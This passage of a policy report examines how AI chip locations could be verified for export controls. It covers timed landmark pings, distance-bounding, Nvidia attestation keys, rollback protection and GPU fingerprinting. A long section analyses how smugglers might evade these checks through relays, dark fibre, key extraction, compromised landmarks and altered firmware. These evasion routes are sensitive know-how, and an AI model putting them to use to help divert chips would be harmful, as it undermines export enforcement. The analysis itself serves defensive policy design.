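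The Johor chip would still pass, but another 2 ms of delay on the network would bring Hainan inside the circle.

Slower computations can add much more uncertainty to the distance estimate. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Each run of the test takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 ms, the distance estimate would be uncertain by more than 4,000 km. Tee and Happel point out that an owner might also speed up the computation, for example by running the chip above its rated speed, and use the time saved to move the chip farther away.

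The layout of a server adds another delay, because the server's central processor (CPU) has to pass messages between the accelerator and the network. Most AI accelerators cannot run the exchange themselves, according to an unsigned paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which builds on the IAPS work and draws on interviews with seven professors. The CPU must be able to relay the accelerator's signed replies but not produce them. Otherwise, a CPU in Johor could reply for a chip in Shenzhen.

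Cryptographers faced a similar timing problem long before anyone wanted to track AI chips. A thief can trick a door lock or payment terminal by relaying its messages to a genuine card somewhere else. In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a defence called the distance-bounding protocol. The lock sends the card a random bit, the card must return a bit immediately, and the lock times the exchange. After many such rounds, the card signs a record of all the bits, so the slow cryptography stays outside the timed part. Someone who tries to answer early has to guess each bit, with an even chance of being right, so the chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

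Door locks need accuracy to within metres. An error of one nanosecond, a billionth of a second, shifts the result by 15 cm, so the designers of such systems worry about how long individual operations in a circuit take. A location check across the internet can tolerate errors a million times larger, but it can use the same design. The chip would give a quick answer that depended on its secret and sign the record later. The quick answer has to come from the chip itself, or the CPU could again reply on its behalf.

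### Indirect cables and congestion

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. IAPS also found that round trips averaged about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

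*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) identifies the conversion of delay into distance as the main source of error in locating computers by timing. Detours and queues can only add time, so they can't make a chip in Shanghai look as if it is in Johor. The practical difficulty is false alarms, because the added time may make a chip that really is in Johor look as if it could be in China.

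Congestion is the easier of the two to handle, because it comes and goes. A landmark can send about 20 challenges in a row and use the fastest reply, which was probably delayed least by queues, rather than an average that includes all the delays. The unsigned paper also recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

Detours last longer, and operators handle them by calibration. The landmarks ping one another across known distances, and the operators plot distance against delay. The unsigned paper recommends drawing a curve above about 95 per cent of the points. If the curve showed that replies taking 10 ms almost never came from more than, say, 600 km away, the operator could use 600 km in place of the strict 1,500 km. A common rule of thumb for the whole internet is that data moves at four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum,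 which gives about 67 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time. A local curve is better than any global rule, though the operators have to redraw it as networks change.

Calibration replaces a physical limit with a statistical estimate, which makes the method less secure when the chip's owner may be cheating. About one pair in twenty was farther apart than the curve would allow, and an owner with an unusually direct private line would be the same kind of exception. Operators could reasonably use the curve to estimate where a chip probably is, but to prove that it is not in China they need a limit that no owner can beat.

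In an example from IAPS, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, about 400 km away. The signal takes 4.665 ms each way. At the speed signals travel in fibre, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, so IAPS concludes that it is implausible that the chip is in China.

The margin is very thin, however, because China's closest point to Osaka, in the north-east near the Russian and North Korean borders, is only about 960 km away. If the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit grows to 1,400 km, and the circle includes Shanghai. The conclusion is therefore sound only if the owner has nothing faster than ordinary fibre, which is probably true of nearly every owner. A landmark in Tokyo would settle the matter.

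In the companion case, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 ms each way, so the fibre limit is 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance from Osaka to Shanghai. China is well inside the circle, but so are many other places. The reply gives officials a reason to ask where the chip is, but it does not show that the company has done anything wrong.

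### Using several landmarks

The signal delay to each landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. That area is usually smaller than any single circle. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the general technique active geolocation, which means estimating where a computer is from its round-trip times to several machines in known places.

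More landmarks help only if some of them are close. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed connections between a rented machine in Sofia and 30 landmarks around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They then tested ten false locations, and the overlap of the circles ruled out nine, including Singapore and New York, but not Reykjavik.

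They did much better with a server containing a B200 chip. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices at known places, and 169 devices got a reply. They discarded one because its time was impossibly short for its registered distance, almost certainly because its registered location was wrong. The nearest of the other 168 got its reply in 0.79 ms, which at the speed of signals in fibre means the server was at most 79 km away. The 168 devices placed the server within 44 km of the data centre named by its provider and ruled out all 11 false locations.

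For a server with an older V100 chip, 167 landmark devices narrowed the location only to within 270 km. The number of landmarks was almost the same, but the closest useful one gave a distance limit of 298 km. Having a landmark near the chip improves the estimate more than adding many distant ones.

IAPS treats a place as covered if it is farther from any restricted country than the distance limit that the local landmark would produce. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe would need only a few landmarks each. In East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, each major city or small region might need its own. IAPS estimates a total of several dozen at most. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500, with the servers close to the world's major data centres. With the larger network,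 fewer chips in permitted places would fail the check.

Operators could rent most of these servers from cloud companies. The unsigned paper recommends choosing data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay. It also recommends particularly dense coverage in Taiwan and South Korea. In countries with less developed networks, internet providers sometimes send domestic traffic abroad and back, so a landmark in the same city as a chip may get slow replies.

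The chip's owner must also let the landmarks' challenges through the data centre's firewall, which normally blocks unexpected messages from outside. The unsigned paper describes a scheme in which the chip contacts one landmark over an encrypted connection, and that landmark passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location.

### Why nearness is easier to prove than position

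A single nearby landmark can prove that a chip is near, because no chip can reply before the signal reaches it. To work out exactly where the chip is, officials need landmarks on several sides and an accurate way to convert delay into distance. They must also know that the chip is not closer than it seems, which is harder to establish because no physical limit prevents a chip in the next room from waiting 20 ms before replying.

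Export enforcement mostly needs the easier proof. If a chip in Johor responds quickly to a landmark in Singapore, officials can rule out every Chinese city without a landmark in China or any knowledge of Chinese networks. Slow and erratic connections inside China do not weaken the test, because a chip there would fail it anyway.

This also gives honest owners a reason to cooperate. A quick reply clears them, and only they can fix a badly configured firewall or a slow connection at their own site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes location checks as a low-cost way for owners to show that they still have their chips. An owner with something to hide can delay or stop the replies, but then the chip does not pass. AI Frontiers notes that deliberate delay also tends to produce an unusually large area where the chip could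 be, which may cover the whole globe.

### Accuracy in internet research

Researchers have been locating computers by timing for more than twenty years, mainly to check where cloud companies keep their customers' data. The published results vary from about 10 km to several hundred:

- IAPS cites recent algorithms with a median error below 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage.
- *GeoFINDR* (2025) located cloud machines to within 22.1 km at best, in tests where the cloud provider lied about their location.
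- Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, achieved 100 km over a large fraction of the area they covered, mainly in the United States. They used 450 landmarks, according to the unsigned paper.
- The unsigned paper reports similar accuracy in Europe with 80 landmarks, selected from a network of 3,500 machines.

These figures are not comparable because they include a best result, a median and a radius that holds for most of a region. The tests also took place where networks are dense and well connected, while export officials care more about Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The unsigned paper itself says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

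Another limitation is that the studies timed replies from servers, virtual machines and internet addresses rather than from AI chips. Even Alpay and Alpay, who worked with AI hardware, timed the server's network connection and not an answer from the chip. Their 44 km result is therefore useful evidence about the network, but it doesn't measure how much a B200's response time varies when it signs a challenge. If the chip added a few milliseconds of uncertainty, accuracy of 100 km would still be ample for Johor, but the result for Gdansk would be unusable.

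### The H100 prototype

By July 2025 a team had shown the method working on an AI chip, an Nvidia H100, using off-the-shelf software. The fullest account is *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the act. The paper describes the team members as data-centre security experts but does not name them. They called themselves "a small team of generalist software engineers" and said the work took a few weeks.

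The prototype timed messages between the H100 and several servers, and used the delays to estimate the chip's location. Transformer reports that the servers came from Google Cloud Run, a service that lets customers run small programs in Google's data centres. The team therefore did not have to build a landmark network. Google's private network may have added some delay, which would make the distance limits looser but not wrong.

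Neither account gives a measured accuracy for the prototype. The foundation puts the median accuracy of ping-based methods in general at about 60 miles (97 km), and the Center for AI Safety puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). The 60-mile figure probably comes from the internet research, where 100 km is a common result. Neither account mentions a trial across many data centres, a measurement of how much the H100's signing time varies, or an attempt to fool the system.

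Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", which seems fair. It showed that an H100 already on the market can take part in a timed, authenticated exchange without new hardware. This is evidence that the idea is more than theoretical, but Commerce cannot learn from it how many chips legitimately in Malaysia would fail the test each month.

Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location software that times messages to the company's servers, and that the software will reportedly come to Blackwell chips first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that the software will be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation services. Customers install the software themselves.

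Nvidia's tool and the H100 prototype, like every timing method, work only when a chip has power and a network connection. A chip may spend weeks in crates and warehouses between the factory and the data centre. If a smuggler diverts it on the way, these methods cannot detect the diversion until someone switches the chip on and connects it.

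## How does a chip prove its identity?

An AI chip proves its identity by signing a message with a secret key that no other chip has. In a location check, the signature on a reply shows which chip sent it. Without it, a smuggler could send an authorised H200 from Johor to Shenzhen and leave a cheap gaming card in the rack to answer the landmark. A serial number would not prevent this, because the gaming card could report the missing chip's number.

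Nvidia's data-centre chips have had suitable keys since the H100. The keys belong to a feature called confidential computing, which lets customers run software on rented machines without the machines' owners seeing their data. An ordinary reseller would probably struggle to forge a signature made with these keys, but Nvidia did not design the feature to withstand an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

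### From a fused key to a signed report

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The chip signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A chip registry could therefore list every chip's public key, and a thief who copied the list could not forge a chip's signed reply.

The proof builds up in five steps, each of which relies on the one before:

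1. **Key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique key into tiny fuses in the chip, where nobody can change it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, a small program built permanently into the silicon checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on. The chip refuses to run any firmware that fails.
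3. **Measurement.** The chip computes a hash (a short digital digest) of each piece of firmware. Changing even one character of the firmware would change the hash.
4. **Attestation.** The chip puts the hashes in a report and signs it.
5. **Verification.** The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia, asks an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of approved values.

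*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces this process on an H100 and describes a chain of five certificates and a report with room for 64 measurements. The chip signs the report with a second key, the attestation key, which it makes by combining its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. It uses the fused key to certify the attestation key. A chip running different firmware would have a different attestation key.

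The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to piece much of this together from driver code, patents and a post by an Nvidia engineer on a developer forum. They could not establish which of two security processors produces the report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are in the trusted part of the chip. But a government relying on these reports would be trusting a design that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

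Relying on a chip's key to prove its identity would also mean trusting the factory. If a factory computer generates the keys and copies them into the chip, someone could keep a copy, so O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key pair.

The report does not include the chip's location. The verifier normally runs on the same server as the chip, in a protected area that the server's owner cannot read. For a location check, the landmark would have to act as the verifier and time the exchange.

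### What an update could add to chips already sold

Nvidia has added security features with each generation. According to a post on Nvidia's developer blog, the V100 authenticated its firmware. The next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against attackers who cause electrical faults. Hopper added attested boot and a permanent starting point for secure boot inside the chip. An update could not add that starting point to an older chip such as the A100, an Ampere chip.

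Hopper and Blackwell chips have the whole chain. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the fused key, secure boot, signed firmware and attestation in both generations. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the firmware versions needed to use confidential computing on the H100 and H200, and on the H20 and H800, slower models Nvidia designed for China.

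An update has already switched on dormant security hardware in chips that customers owned. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* notes that the H100 reached the market in late 2022 but got software support for confidential computing only in July 2023. Full confidential computing also needs a recent Intel or AMD processor in the server. A location check could probably do without most of it, because the landmark needs the chip's signature and handles no customer data.

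A further update could therefore plausibly add the missing routine for answering a landmark. IAPS judged a software-only version feasible in the near future. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that new firmware for several components of existing accelerators could also let owners prove things about how they use their chips.

According to the same paper, such updates would need substantial help from the chip's designer. Secure boot rejects firmware without the designer's signature, so the Commerce Department could not add a location check to the H100's firmware unless Nvidia wrote it or at least signed it. The chip's owner would then have to install the update, and an owner planning to smuggle the chip would have little reason to do so unless the chip stopped working without a renewed licence.

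### Timing a chip that signs slowly

A distance-bounding protocol would time a quick answer and leave the slow signature until afterwards, but a careless version of this would be useless.

Suppose the landmark accepts an echo as the quick answer, and the chip is in Shenzhen while its old server is still in Johor. The server's CPU echoes the random number at once, forwards it to Shenzhen, and passes back the chip's signature a moment later. Because the reply is fast and the signature is valid, the check wrongly places the chip in Johor.

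The quick answer must therefore depend on a secret that the chip has and the CPU does not. A protocol could do this as follows:

1. The landmark and the chip agree on a fresh secret, using an encrypted connection that ends inside the chip. The CPU carries the messages but cannot read them.
2. The landmark sends a long random number and starts its clock.
3. The chip combines the number with the secret, using a fast cryptographic function, and returns the result.
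4. The landmark stops its clock and checks the answer.
5. The chip signs a record of the whole exchange, including the first step, and attests to the firmware it is running.

The number has to be long. If it were a single bit, the CPU could request both possible answers from the distant chip in advance and store them. Modified firmware could also give the secret to the CPU, which the final attestation is meant to rule out.

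The fast function should take microseconds. Ten microseconds of uncertainty would add only 1.5 km to the distance limit.

When Nvidia's chips start up in confidential mode, their firmware already sets up temporary secrets with driver software on the CPU, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The CPU therefore has the same secrets and could compute the quick answer itself. A location check would need a separate secret, shared only by the chip and the landmark.

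The H100 appears to have the hardware for this. Gu and colleagues report that one of its internal processors has dedicated circuits for AES, a fast, widely used cipher. That processor could probably produce a quick answer after a firmware update, though someone would have to measure how much its response time varies.

### Preventing a return to old firmware

Old versions of signed firmware keep their valid signatures, so an owner could install firmware with a location check, pass the check, and then reinstall an older version that lacks it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns of the same trick under an international agreement, where a country could attest to the latest rules and then secretly go back to the old ones.

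With rollback protection, the chip stores a minimum firmware version number in memory that keeps its contents without power, and it will not run anything older. Updates can raise this number but never lower it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) recommends that the chip include the minimum in its attestation. The minimum shows which versions the chip can no longer run, which the current version number alone does not.

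*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of AMD's Milan server processors, shows that without this protection an attacker can always reinstall an old, flawed version of one component and exploit it. AMD limited the damage by tying the processor's attestation key to the firmware version, so an attacker who reinstalls the old version cannot compute the key for the new one. The H100's attestation key also depends on its firmware. A landmark that accepted only keys from recent versions would therefore detect the old firmware at the next check, but it could not stop the owner from using the chip between checks.

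The H100 has some rollback protection. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief, which says that a security controller on the H100 NVL, one version of the chip, implements "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Nertney and Mandakolathur list rollback attacks among the threats that confidential computing should resist. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that the company does not support returning to Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after installing version 1.8.0, but this does not establish that the hardware would block the downgrade.

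Petrie infers from the product brief that the H100 has all the features he considers essential for enforcing export controls through firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites the same brief but calls the H100's rollback protection "likely not sufficiently secure" and says that new chips could be needed.

In their survey, Scher and Thiergart ask whether the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, so they assume an attacker with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend. They do not identify a flaw, but they see little sign that existing chips have had extremely rigorous security testing. Their verdict is reasonable for such an agreement, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a reseller in Malaysia could defeat the H100's protection.

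The controller itself may be a weak point. Gu and colleagues identify it as a separate Microchip component that starts before the main chip's security processors and is not always present. The main chip also checks firmware signatures, but a signature check alone would accept an old version. The brief does not make clear whether the main chip would also refuse old firmware if someone bypassed the controller.

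### What tamper resistance would add

All these protections assume that the private key stays inside the chip. If an owner extracted it, another machine could sign in the chip's place, and the check would measure that machine's location instead of the chip's. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue for remote location checks.

The protection described in Nvidia's white paper covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a probe to the connection between the chip and the CPU, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring, which is difficult and could easily destroy the chip. But O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper.

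Engineers use several terms for protection against physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues define them this way:

- **Tamper-resistant** hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not for all of them.
- **Tamper-evident** hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with it.
- **Tamper-respondent** hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.
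- **Tamper-proof** hardware defeats every attacker who matters, given their skills and budgets.

For export controls, tamper-evident hardware might be enough if inspectors can visit. A broken seal would give them a reason to investigate, even if someone had already extracted the key inside.

Stronger designs put the chip in an enclosure that detects intrusion. A fine electrical mesh could line the walls, and cutting it would make the device erase the key that the chip needs to start. Some commercial security modules already do this. In another design, the device derives a key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so drilling a hole changes the key and makes the encrypted contents unreadable, even if the device has no power at the time.

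Security modules are small and run cool, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without leaving an opening for tampering. The enclosure also makes repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues add that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips, and that a false alarm that erases keys would be expensive. Detectors that need electricity also need a battery during shipping, when smugglers may have unsupervised access to the chip.

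Manufacturers could build better key storage into future chips, or fit a secure processor and enclosure around existing ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips would take at least two years to develop and test, and more than another year to make up a large share of the chips in use. The processor and enclosure might take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install. These estimates are rough, and Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. To install the add-on hardware, someone would have to find the existing chips and get physical access, which is difficult if the chips have already gone missing.

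| Feature | Hopper and Blackwell chips now | What a location check would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Unique fused key | Yes | Nothing new, unless the owner can mount a skilled physical attack |
| Secure boot and signed firmware | Yes | Nothing new, with the same exception |
| Attestation | Yes | Software that lets a landmark request it |
| Quick answer that only the chip can give | Not in Nvidia's documentation | Probably a firmware update |
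| Rollback protection | Yes, at least on the H100 NVL | Independent testing, and perhaps new silicon against a state |
| Protection against skilled physical attack | Outside Nvidia's aims for confidential computing | New silicon or an added enclosure |

### Have AI systems broken the signatures?

The public does not yet know whether the cryptographic weaknesses that AI systems found in 2026 affect these chips. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but did not name the algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break. H100s almost certainly use an older type of key, based on elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether that type is safe. The attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering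 cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) were on a different signature scheme and a weakened form of AES, and affected no production systems. If elliptic-curve signatures were broken, a firmware update might add a new scheme but could not replace the key fused into the chip.

### Identifying a chip without a key

Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method would avoid the problem of stolen keys by identifying a chip from its small manufacturing differences. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would test it and record the result as its fingerprint. Landmarks would later send the chip a request to repeat the test.

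The test measures small differences in timing. An H200 contains more than a hundred processing units that work in parallel. The program makes them race to read a shared counter and add one to it, so the first unit to arrive reads zero, the next reads one, and so on. The order varies from chip to chip, and the numbers the units read over many rounds form the fingerprint. Tee and Happel refined the program by trial and error because Nvidia does not publish the chip's inner workings. They do not identify the physical variations that cause the timing differences.

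A single fingerprint would be easy to copy and replay, so each test starts from a number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, and the owner cannot prepare that fingerprint in advance without guessing the seed.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud service Vast.ai and tested no other chip model. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory record and used the other two as later checks. They then matched each check to the most similar record among all 24 chips.

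| Method | Correct matches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

With one run, the method picked the wrong chip about once in 80 attempts. With two runs, it made no errors in this sample, but the confidence interval includes error rates of up to 1.5 per cent, which would mean 1,500 mistakes when checking 100,000 chips. In a smaller test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

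These are good results for a first attempt, but the task was in some ways easier than a real check. The program only had to find the closest of 24 records. A landmark would have to check whether a reply was close enough to one particular chip's record, and the reply might come from an unregistered chip. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use. A chip that ran hotter after a move to another permitted data centre might fail the check for that reason alone.

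Registering a chip would also take about 23 seconds per seed, for eight runs of 2.9 seconds each. A manufacturer that wanted a fresh seed each day for three years would need about seven hours with each chip. The program runs on existing H200s without new hardware, but registering a chip already sold would require some other proof of its identity, such as its key or an inspector's visit.

The long running time also makes it hard to combine the fingerprint with a location check. Timing a separate quick answer would not help, because if the owner had extracted the chip's key, a decoy in Johor could give that answer while the real chip computed the fingerprint in Shenzhen. The landmark would therefore have to time the fingerprint itself, and even a small variation in the running time would make the distance limit useless.

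An attacker might also learn to predict a chip's fingerprints by computer simulation, without having the chip. Tee and Happel have not shown that this is impossible, and say it would take several rounds of attempted attacks to find out. They suggest developing many tests and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had learned to fake the known ones could not be sure of passing a new one.

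## How could location checks be evaded?

A smuggler could try to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, but this is hard and usually requires a loose limit on response time, an approved site near the Chinese border, or a copy of the chip's secret key. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet so that it never responds to location checks. This is easy and costs almost nothing, though the missing responses may prompt questions.

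### Added delay

A chip's owner controls the network around it and can delay its replies or route them indirectly, but this cannot make the chip look closer to a landmark. The landmark measures the response time, and a longer time gives a larger maximum distance. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 ms to answer a Singapore landmark, and any added delay increases that time. With several landmarks, delay enlarges the circle of possible locations around each one, but the chip's true location stays inside all of them.

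Added delay makes the location result less precise, which can help an evader near a border. IAPS gives the example of a chip registered in Gdansk but running in Kaliningrad. A little delay would widen the possible area to include both cities, and a chip that really was in Gdansk could produce the same reading on a slow network.

A hard time limit, which IAPS proposes, stops owners from passing the check by stalling, but some honest owners with bad connections will miss the limit and have to explain why.

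Delaying replies is a more serious threat if the operator calculates a chip's most likely position instead of a maximum distance. An owner who knows where the landmarks are can delay the replies to some more than others to shift the estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues, in which such attacks moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Shorter moves were more likely to escape detection. Requiring a fast reply from a nearby landmark avoids the problem, because adding delays can't make a reply arrive sooner.

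### Faster links

A private cable can make a chip seem closer than it is if operators have calibrated their limit to typical internet speeds. Suppose they treat a 10 ms reply as proof that a chip is within 600 km. Over a direct fibre line, a chip 1,000 km away could reply in that time and pass the check without appearing unusual.

The evader would need "dark fibre", which is unused optical cable already in the ground. IAPS estimates that leasing one strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. It adds that many of the likely adversaries probably already have access to such lines. IAPS found no published calculation of how far an evader could shift a location this way, because most researchers assume that nobody will try.

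A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum would close this gap completely, but many more chips in permitted locations would fail the check. One proposal, in an unsigned paper that builds on IAPS's work, is to check suspicious readings against network routes and internet providers' records. The risk remains near a border, though it is small in Johor because no cable could carry a reply from mainland China to Singapore within 13 ms.

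### Relayed replies

A smuggler could leave a machine in Johor that forwards each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen and sends the signed answer back. The signature would be genuine, and the traffic would appear to come from the approved site. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that owners can route location pings through proxy networks fairly easily. This is a good objection to any check based on internet addresses, but a weaker one to a timing check, because forwarding the challenge adds a delay.

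Whether the landmark notices depends on how much slack the operator allows for honest chips with slow connections. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the length of relay that an evader can hide. If T is the slowest reply the operator accepts and T<sub>min</sub> is the fastest reply from an honest chip, then:

**hidden distance ≈ v(T − T<sub>min</sub>)/2**

Here v is the speed of light in fibre, so each millisecond of slack lets a chip be moved about 100 km without failing the check. If chips that are really in Johor take between 2 and 30 ms to respond and the operator accepts all of those times, the 28 ms of slack would let a chip be moved 2,800 km, which is far enough to reach Shenzhen. A limit of 13 ms would reduce that distance to 1,100 km.

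Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, propose reducing the slack by building a 5G radio into the chip's package. A mobile base station at the approved site would act as the landmark, so the server's software and the public internet would no longer add unpredictable delays. They simulated this with ordinary 5G and with a low-latency version meant for uses such as remote surgery. In each case they set the time limit so that only one honest reply in a thousand would fail.

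| Length of relay | Replies rejected, ordinary 5G | Replies rejected, low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary 5G is bad at detecting relays because a device has to wait its turn to transmit, for up to 10 ms in this simulation. A reply delayed by a relay is often sent in the same turn as a direct reply would have been, so the delay can't be measured.

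Repeated checks can expose shorter relays. Rajaraman and colleagues flag a chip if it fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks, where an honest chip would fail about one. In their simulations of low-latency 5G, this rule flagged all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay, and none of the 20 honest chips. That would probably be enough for Gdansk, but not for Lạng Sơn, which is 15 km from China.

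These are simulations of a single chip on an otherwise idle network. The design also needs new chips and a private base station at every approved site. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how to set the time limit without interference from the chip's owner. An owner who slowed the honest replies during calibration could get a longer limit and use the extra time to evade later checks.

### Extracted keys

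A smuggler who extracted a chip's signing key could make the chip appear closer to a landmark than it is, which timing checks otherwise prevent. If the smuggler copied the key from an H200 to a cheap computer in Johor and sent the H200 to Shenzhen, the computer would answer the Singapore landmark in 2 ms with a valid signature. The speed of light would still limit how far away the computer could be, but the result would no longer show where the H200 is. Tighter timing and extra landmarks would not help, because the computer would pass every check.

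Tee and Happel name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract a chip's key. Each chip has its own key, so a laboratory would have to repeat the work for every chip, without destroying it, because a smuggler wants to run the chip afterwards. That probably makes extraction uneconomic for now. A cheap, repeatable method would change that, and a stolen copy of the factory's key records could expose thousands of chips at once.

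The main proposed defence is an enclosure that reacts to intrusion. Scher and Thiergart describe a version, with its own secure processor, in which an attempt to extract the key could make the chip destroy itself. They warn that the supplier of the enclosure or processor might have built in a hidden way to extract the key. Fingerprinting would avoid stored keys, but it is still too slow to combine with precise timing. For chips already on sale, the practical safeguard is physical inspection. An inspector who opens the rack could find that a cheap computer has replaced an H200, unless the owner has disguised the rack as well.

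### Compromised landmarks

A landmark is an ordinary server, and someone who took control of it could report that a chip replied in 2 ms when it really took 30 ms. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which false reports from a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

An attacker would need to break into a landmark server remotely or get physical access to it. IAPS is most worried about landmarks inside China, where the Chinese military could reach them. Checks on chips in Malaysia do not need landmarks in China.

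The unsigned paper recommends the method in *BFT-PoLoc*, which stays accurate when a limited fraction of the landmarks give false readings. It also recommends running the landmark software in a protected area of each server, so the operator can confirm that nobody has altered it. But if only one landmark is close enough to clear a chip, its reading can't be checked against others. IAPS suggests putting several landmarks in different places within each important city, which would help here, but notes that this costs more and gives attackers more servers to target.

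Attackers could also set up a false landmark. Rajaraman and colleagues consider a fake base station that copies the identity of an approved one. They propose detecting it by comparing the chip's report with the mobile carrier's own records, but have not simulated this defence. For checks over the internet, a false landmark matters mainly if the chip itself determines whether it is in a permitted place. It cannot fool an operator who sends the challenges from genuine servers and times the replies there.

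### Altered firmware

The owner of a server controls its operating system and drivers. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Nvidia's opt-in monitoring service depends on software that the data centre's operator installs and can therefore disable or remove. A better design would use that software only to carry messages, while the landmark timed the chip's replies and the chip signed them. Someone who altered the software could then block or delay a reply, but not forge one.

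Altered firmware on the chip itself would be more serious, because it could send the chip's secrets to another machine. The chip rejects firmware without Nvidia's signature, so an evader would need Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in firmware that Nvidia had already signed. Such a flaw would probably affect every chip of the same model, making it far more valuable to a smuggler than the key from one chip.

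Nvidia could fix most flaws with an update. The operator would then see either an outdated version or no valid reply from a chip on which someone still exploited the flaw. Updates can't fix flaws that Nvidia has not found, or flaws in the boot program that is built permanently into the silicon.

### Chips that never answer

A location check cannot track a chip during shipping, which is when smugglers often divert chips. In August 2025, according to Rajaraman and colleagues, federal prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. A chip diverted like this might never report its location. Officials could set a deadline for its first report, but by then the chip might have been running in Shenzhen for weeks.

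Chips can also run without an internet connection, and some legitimate data centres isolate theirs for security. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites these sites as a reason to allow audits instead of pings. A smuggler can isolate chips too, and an H200 in Shenzhen would work normally without ever contacting a landmark unless its firmware required regular permission to keep running. Huizenga's June amendment does not direct Commerce to require that. The operator of the location checks would have only the chip's last confirmed location and the date.

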